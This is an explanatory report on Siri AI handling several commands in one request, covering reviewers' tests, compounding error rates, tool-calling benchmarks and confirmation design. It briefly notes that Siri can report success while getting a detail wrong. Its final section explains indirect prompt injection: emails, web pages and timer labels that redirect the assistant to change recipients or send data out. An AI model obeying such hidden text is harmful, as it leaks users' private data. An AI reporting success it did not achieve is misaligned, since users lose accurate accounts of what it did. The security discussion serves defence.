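These mistakes are easy to overlook. A user notices at once if Siri refuses to send a message, but may not notice that a calendar has only nine of ten games until the family misses the tenth. A tester who checks only that events have appeared will count some failures as successes. The Verge's test would be more informative if the article gave the number of events on the flyer and the number Siri got right.

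### Follow-up requests

The most detailed tests are of conversations. Cult of Mac's tester began with a keynote demonstration about concert tickets. Siri and ChatGPT both got the first version of the question wrong. Siri said that the singer Alice Merton had no upcoming dates in the United States and didn't mention a festival in Germany the following week. The tester then asked about a Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit, and Siri found it. It went on to explain how to get tickets, set a reminder for the ticket lottery and, after a delay, play one of her new singles.

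This took four requests with one command each, so the result supports what Apple said about context and tells us little about Bloomberg's report.

Cult of Mac describes another, more relevant Apple demonstration, in which Apple's Justin Titi asked Siri about World Cup games, dishes from the two competing countries and a recipe from his daughter, then had it combine the dishes into a menu and text the menu to a group chat. The description doesn't make clear whether Titi asked for the menu and the text in one request or two. If he made one request, it contained two dependent commands and was a clearer example than anything in Apple's June press releases.

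Siri gave Cult of Mac's tester the menu as a table instead of the long list it made for Titi. The tester then accepted Siri's offer of a shopping list. The article doesn't mention sending the menu to anyone, so the comparison lacks the step that would have tested dependent commands.

In Techlicious' alarm test, the user first asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned both on when told to. The last request involved two actions, but Siri had just listed the alarms, so it mainly had to recognize what "those" meant.

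Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* was less positive about conversations. Its reviewer, a longtime Gemini user, found in June that the developer beta had trouble with some follow-ups and was less fluid than Gemini Live, Google's spoken chat mode.

For many tasks, follow-up requests may work well enough that users won't miss combining commands. When Pogue asked for the date of his son's college family weekend, Siri gave it and offered to add it to the calendar. Saying yes gives the same result as asking Siri to find and add the date in one request, and the user has a chance to notice a wrong date first.

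That chance is sometimes worth having. When Pogue was hungry and asked for "the closest food of any kind", Siri directed him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building, and he lost a few minutes in the heat. If he had also asked Siri to send the directions to his wife in the same request, she could have gone there too.

Combined requests are better when the user has no hands free or can't look at the screen, and when the commands are unrelated. If someone asks for the weather, Siri has little basis for suggesting a text to their wife about dinner.

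### Pogue's 125 tests and other verdicts on the release

Pogue's 125 tests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" In the follow-up post, he summarized the results as "It's so much better than you think". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that the assistant works and reported "some surprising successes and a few failures". He thought the failures mainly showed that Siri needs to connect to more apps, including Apple's Health app.

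A few failures in 125 attempts would be a very good result for an assistant with Siri's history. It would also fit the explanation that missing app actions hold Siri back more than misunderstood sentences do. But neither of those summaries separates requests with several commands from the rest, and a high score for finding a license number doesn't show that Siri can handle such requests.

Other reviewers also had trouble remembering to use Siri at all. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) describes relying on it before only for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car, because it had failed at so much else. Snell had got out of the habit too. People who have spent years giving Siri short commands aren't likely to start with long ones, which may be partly why so few reviews include them.

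Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, had found the Siri of iOS 18.1 to be little more than the old command system underneath. In June 2026, for *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), Heer gave the first beta a set of requests from an old Siri demonstration. The new Siri flawlessly handled the first request, for "a romantic place for Italian food near my office", which had always confused the previous version. By late September, in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026), Heer was calling it "really capable software".

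Heer's main complaint was speed. Siri took several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. For podfeet, Siri took five to ten seconds to pass on a garage door command and sometimes didn't register it at all. If Siri runs three slow commands one after another in a combined request, the user may wait longer than it would take to do the same things by hand.

Viticci called the new Siri "hit or miss" in a September review, and podfeet used the same phrase in October. In the same review, Viticci wrote that Siri is "undeniably" better than before at its typical tasks, and that its connection to Apple's apps makes it nicer to use than anything else available. Viticci's main reservation was that it can't work through long tasks as an agent does. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, had similarly described the July public beta as practical but plain.

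The verdicts differ partly because people asked for different things. Most entries in Pogue's log are look-ups, such as a flight time, a hotel membership number or the name of a restaurant from an earlier trip. podfeet was also delighted with look-ups. When asked about a donation to an app's developer, Siri found a thank-you email and a completed reminder within a second or two. podfeet's complaints are mostly about actions, including the messages, the reminders and the garage door.

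Bloomberg's examples are also mostly actions. Siri has to create an appointment and send a message, and only the weather request is a look-up. The reviewers' enthusiasm is probably deserved, but it applies most clearly to the part of Siri least related to the reported feature.

### Comparisons with other assistants

Several testers compared Siri AI with its competitors, usually on finding information. For *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, Grabham (2026) put the same ten questions to both assistants in June. This is a reasonable way to compare answers, but a weaker test of which assistant can reliably create an appointment and send a message.

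Viticci compared Siri with ChatGPT in two everyday situations. At the seaside, Siri identified an Italian Navy training ship from a photo in about five seconds, while ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30 seconds because of the extra steps in the app. When Viticci wanted to know when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer, Siri couldn't find the right email, but ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, listed the weeks in a minute.

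The second comparison is more relevant to commands that depend on each other, because if a search fails, the next command has no result to act on. MacStories advised against treating Siri AI as a replacement for agents that can perform "multiple actions in one chain of events". But Siri may still be the better choice for two or three short commands in Apple's own apps, because it has access to the iPhone.

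### What the tests can show about success rates

A single test can show that Siri is able to handle a kind of request, but it gives almost no information about how often Siri succeeds. If Siri succeeded only 5 percent of the time, a tester who tried once could still see it work. Likewise, Viticci's failed screenshot request could have been the one failure in 20 attempts. Even 20 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

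Siri doesn't always respond to the same request in the same way, so chance affects the results. Telegram messages usually worked for podfeet but sometimes didn't. MacStories reported that some questions in the beta produced an error when spoken but a normal answer when typed a few seconds later. A request for Phoebe Bridgers' latest single got the right song only when spoken.

Pogue's 125 requests are a much larger sample, but he chose them himself, and a journalist looking for interesting examples will ask Siri different things than everyday users do. A random selection of 125 requests would give Siri's overall success rate to within about 9 percentage points. The margin for combined requests alone depends on how many there were. If there were ten, for example, it would be about 31 points either way, too wide to distinguish a good feature from a mediocre one.

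A better test would repeat each combined request many times and also try each of its commands separately. For example, Siri might get the weather right 95 percent of the time, and the appointment and the message 90 percent of the time each. If combining them caused no extra errors and the failures were unrelated, all three would work in about 77 percent of attempts. A result of 60 percent would mean that combining the commands makes Siri less reliable. About 100 attempts would measure the rate to within 10 points. The tester would also have to check the calendar and the sent messages, since Siri can report success and still get a detail wrong.

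Such a test should probably wait for iOS 27.3, which MacStories expects in January if Apple keeps to its usual schedule. The skills in that update can chain up to 32 tool calls, far more than the two actions in Viticci's screenshot request. Repeating that request, first with Apple Frames and then with an editing action in Apple's Photos app, could show whether the shortcut was the problem.

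## What can go wrong when one request sets off several actions?

Each extra action is another chance for a request to go wrong. If every action succeeds 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, three actions all succeed about 86 percent of the time and five about 77 percent. Some mistakes are hard to notice, and others, such as a message to the wrong person, are hard to undo. Apple's main safeguard is to have Siri ask before it does something risky, which also gives some protection against instructions that strangers hide in emails and web pages. But if Siri asks too often, combined requests lose their advantage.

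### How errors add up

If each of *n* actions succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. For three actions at 95 percent each, that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

Real failures are rarely independent. If the phone loses its connection or Siri mishears the sentence, all three actions may fail together. If they only ever fail together, the whole request succeeds 95 percent of the time. If no two ever fail in the same request, the three 5 percent risks add up to 15 percent, and the request succeeds 85 percent of the time. This is the worst case, and assuming independence gives a success rate close to it. For five actions, the success rate can range from 75 to 95 percent.

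A bigger worry is that each action's success rate may fall below 95 percent when commands are combined, because a longer sentence is harder to interpret and the model has more tools to choose from. If it drops to 90 percent, three independent actions all succeed only 73 percent of the time.

When commands depend on earlier ones, 95 percent has to mean the chance that an action succeeds if the earlier ones did. The chance that they all succeed is still 86 percent, but a failed action can be worse for the user because it also stops the commands that need its result.

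Checking and retrying can help a lot. Suppose Siri detects every failure and retries once, again with a 95 percent chance of success. Each action then fails only 0.25 percent of the time, and all three succeed more than 99 percent of the time. If Siri detects only half of its failures, all three succeed about 92 percent of the time. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) presents a method for tool calling based on this idea.

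These figures are optimistic because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If Siri mishears "Anna" as "Hannah" and the user knows a Hannah, a check may find nothing wrong. Retrying can also do harm. If a message went out but the app was slow to report it, a retry sends it again.

### Kinds of mistakes

A dropped command is easy to miss because the rest of the request works. The model can leave out a command, or Siri can stop listening too soon. PhoneArena's *Apple reveals Siri AI known issues and workarounds* reports that Siri AI in the iOS 27 betas could treat a pause as the end of a request. People are more likely to pause in a long request to think about what else they want. They can use the accessibility settings to make Siri wait longer.

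Siri can also misinterpret what a word refers to. In "Tell Priya I'm having lunch with Anna and send her the address," "her" could be either woman. Apple's notes for the eighth beta, which PhoneArena summarized shortly before the public release, listed a similar problem with photos. If a user selected some photos from Siri's search results and said "Send these," Siri might send every photo in the results.

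The order can matter even for commands that don't use each other's results. "Text Anna that I'm boarding and turn on airplane mode" works only in that order, because airplane mode cuts off the connection the text needs. Software that runs independent commands at the same time, or in whichever order is fastest, has to recognize such cases.

The most awkward failures happen when Siri completes one action and then can't complete the next. If someone says, "Text everyone that dinner is at eight at Luigi's and book a table," Siri might send the text before finding that the restaurant is full. That follows the order of the sentence, but a human assistant would book first. A sensible rule is to leave irreversible actions until last, unless the user clearly wants them earlier.

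In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked how the system handles an action that fails or partly completes during a longer task. An Apple engineer replied only that the question belonged in a different part of the forum. Apple's *App Intents updates* (2026) lists a feature that lets an app clean up after a canceled action and check whether the user canceled it or it ran out of time. An app can use this to clean up its own data but not to undo another app's action, so a restaurant app couldn't recall a text sent from Messages.

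### What tests of language models show

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of tool calling. The test gives a model a request and descriptions of some tools. For many questions, a program then compares the structure of the model's calls with the correct answer, without running the tools.

In its "parallel" questions, the model has to make several independent calls. For example, one request asks for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that the name "multiple" is misleading, because those questions offer several tools but require only one call. "Parallel multiple" questions offer several tools and require several calls. None of these categories tests commands that depend on each other.

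In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 questions from the leaderboard. A model got credit only if it made every necessary call with the right details. The table shows the average scores for ordinary tool calls.

| Category | Calls needed | Questions written for the test | Questions from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
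| Simple | One | 86.1% | 76.6% |
| Multiple | One, with several tools to choose from | 95.4% | 73.1% |
| Parallel | Several | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Parallel multiple | Several, with several tools to choose from | 85.5% | 66.1% |

Asking for several calls made almost no difference to scores on the questions written for the test, but it lowered scores on questions from real users by about ten points compared with simple questions. If two calls failed independently, a 76.6 percent success rate for one would mean 59 percent for both. The models did better than that, perhaps because their failures clustered or because the parallel questions were easier in other ways. Most of the real-user categories had only about 25 questions, so the differences are rough.

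The scores probably understate what the models can do. GPT-4o, from November 2024, got 81.9 percent overall, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 72.2 percent. It seems more likely that the strict scoring rejects some reasonable answers from newer models than that OpenAI's models got worse at this.

Patel and colleagues also tested requests that need the same action 7 to 48 times, such as looking up the populations of a list of countries. Ten of the 14 models never left out a call. GPT-5 began to leave some out above 13 calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 began somewhere between 70 and 72. Apple's own example is adding a team's home games to a calendar, and a baseball team plays 81 of those in a season, though few people will ask Siri for 70 or more things. Siri uses different models, and a calendar app could accept many events in one call, so these results show only that long lists need checking.

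The researchers tested dependent calls with 52 tasks, using chains of 2 to 20 calls. The best two models got 51 right. Ten of the tasks needed at least 13 calls. A model that got each call right 95 percent of the time would complete a 13-call chain only about half the time, so these models must have been much more reliable than that on each call. But the tools were dummies that returned whatever the model had sent, so a model that needed a circumference for its next call had to calculate it. That is easier than dealing with a maps app that returns the wrong restaurant.

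GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, scored lowest on both the main test (66.7 percent) and the chains (69.2 percent). Assistants that rely on small models may have similar trouble, but GPT-5-nano runs on a server and dates from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to Apple's on-device models.

*SimpleTool* (2026) discusses Mobile Actions, a benchmark closer to phone use. One of its requests is "Turn on my flashlight and show me the nearest bookstore on the map." SimpleTool's method produces one call at a time, so the researchers split each combined request into separate questions and gave the model the earlier calls. A score per call will look better than a score for the whole request, because getting each of two calls right 95 percent of the time can mean getting both right only 90 percent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the earlier calls in training to teach the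 model that order doesn't matter, which is true for the flashlight and the map but not for the text and airplane mode.

Apple researchers addressed that problem in *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test in which actions change a simulated environment and some tools work only when that environment is in the right state. For example, a phone can't send a text while its cellular service is off. A simulated user answers the model's questions. The test checks for milestones along the way as well as the final result, so a model can succeed by more than one route.

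Even the best models of the time struggled with these hidden dependencies, with converting details into a standard form, and with requests that lacked necessary information. The results are too old to describe current models, but the method is still better suited to Siri than comparing calls with an answer key, because it would show whether the text was sent before the phone went offline.

Models also differ in how many calls they make at once, which affects speed and cost. According to *E-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.5 averaged about two calls per round and used 1.12 million tokens per task, while models that made at least four calls per round used fewer tokens. Those tasks are much longer than usual Siri requests, but making too few calls at once could also slow down a three-command request.

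### Asking first

Siri can prevent some mistakes by asking the user to confirm risky actions. Actions built with Apple's schemas get a risk rating automatically. An Apple engineer wrote in *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri "may" confirm actions with side effects, so developers can't count on it every time. Developers can also add their own confirmations, and Apple's documentation for *requestConfirmation()* tells them to do so before any work that could be destructive or unsafe. Since June 2026, they have also been able to mark an item as shared or public so Siri asks before making a sensitive change to it.

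Confirmations take time and attention. A user who combines three commands in one request normally speaks once instead of three times. If Siri asks the user to confirm each command, the user has to respond three more times, which is more work than giving three separate commands that need no confirmation. The user also can't make the request and then get on with cooking or driving.

Suppose each confirmation takes four seconds and Siri gets 95 percent of messages right. The user then spends 80 seconds on confirmations for every mistake caught, which may be reasonable for messages to an employer but not for kitchen timers. If Siri improves to 99 percent, the time rises to nearly seven minutes per mistake, and by then most people will say yes without listening.

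Siri used to read each message back and ask before sending it, which MacRumors' *iOS 16* called a nuisance in long conversations. In 2022, Apple let users turn off this confirmation. According to Apple's *Use Siri to get answers from ChatGPT on iPhone*, iPhone users can also turn off the confirmation that may appear before Siri sends a request to ChatGPT.

It would be better for Siri to ask for approval once per request. Siri could look everything up, prepare the appointment and the message, and then show both to the user, who could catch a wrong name or a missing command in a few seconds. If one command depended on the result of another, Siri would have to wait until it had the details before asking. However, Apple's documents describe a check for each action and do not mention one for a whole request.

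A confirmation also has to be accurate. In the eighth beta, when someone asked Siri to add photos to an album, the prompt could overstate how many photos Siri would add, so a careful user might have canceled a correct action.

### Reporting and undoing

A summary after the actions run is less work for the user than a confirmation beforehand, because it doesn't need an answer. From "Timer set for 30 minutes, reminder at 6:25", the user can notice a dropped command or a wrong time, which they couldn't do from "Done". The summary should come from records of the actions that ran, since a model that missed a command might also omit it from the summary. A summary comes too late to stop a message from being sent, but early enough for the user to send a correction.

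The developer who asked about partly completed tasks also wanted to know whether Apple supports a record of everything Siri has done for a user in an app. Nobody in the thread answered either question. Such a record would be most useful for long lists, such as 81 calendar entries, which would take too long to read aloud.

Undo adds no extra steps when the request succeeds. Apple lets developers make an action reversible, which suits changes to a calendar or a photo. Undo is much less useful for messages, because even if the app can withdraw one, the recipient may already have read it. Combined requests also make "Undo that" ambiguous, since the user could mean the last action or all of them.

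These limits suggest letting Siri take reversible actions without asking and report them afterwards, while requiring confirmation only for messages, payments and permanent deletions. Apple's older guidelines already required confirmation for tasks with financial impact.

### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

Text that Siri reads can also cause it to do something the user never asked for. As Scientific American explains, an email or web page can reach the model in the same stream as the user's request, and the model may treat part of that text as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the assistant already has permission to read the text.

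Apple's security talk for developers distinguishes two effects. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the user wanted, so a message meant for the user's mother might go to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker gets the model to choose a different action. A user might ask for a summary of an email, and the model might instead open a web page that sends the email to the attacker.

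The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private data, process text from outsiders and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An ordinary combined request can involve all three. "Summarize the email from the school and text it to my wife" requires Siri to read a private inbox, process text someone else wrote and send a message. A request for a timer and the weather carries far less risk.

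Setting a timer can also be risky. Apple points out that an attacker's text could cause the model to write instructions into the timer's label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and may follow the instructions. This is why Siri may ask the user to confirm some timers but not others.

Some of the safeguards Apple recommends, such as requiring confirmation or an unlocked phone, work the same way whatever text the model has processed. Developers can make the unlocking rules in Apple's schemas stricter but not looser. They can also remove sensitive details from the model's input so that it can't leak them. Apple also recommends marking outside text as untrusted, but this is less dependable because an attacker may be able to write text that causes the model to ignore the marking.

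Apple says it used some of these measures when it designed Siri AI, but doesn't specify which. It also tells developers that prompt injection is still an active area of research and that they should aim to reduce the risk. Users can also reduce it by giving Siri less to read. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) is an Electronic Frontier Foundation guide to doing this. But Siri can't combine commands that involve an app it isn't allowed to use.

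Confirmation is probably the most important of these protections for messages, but it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. If a hidden instruction changes the recipient, Siri may show the wrong name and ask whether to send the message. Someone who has approved the last hundred messages without a problem could easily approve that one too.
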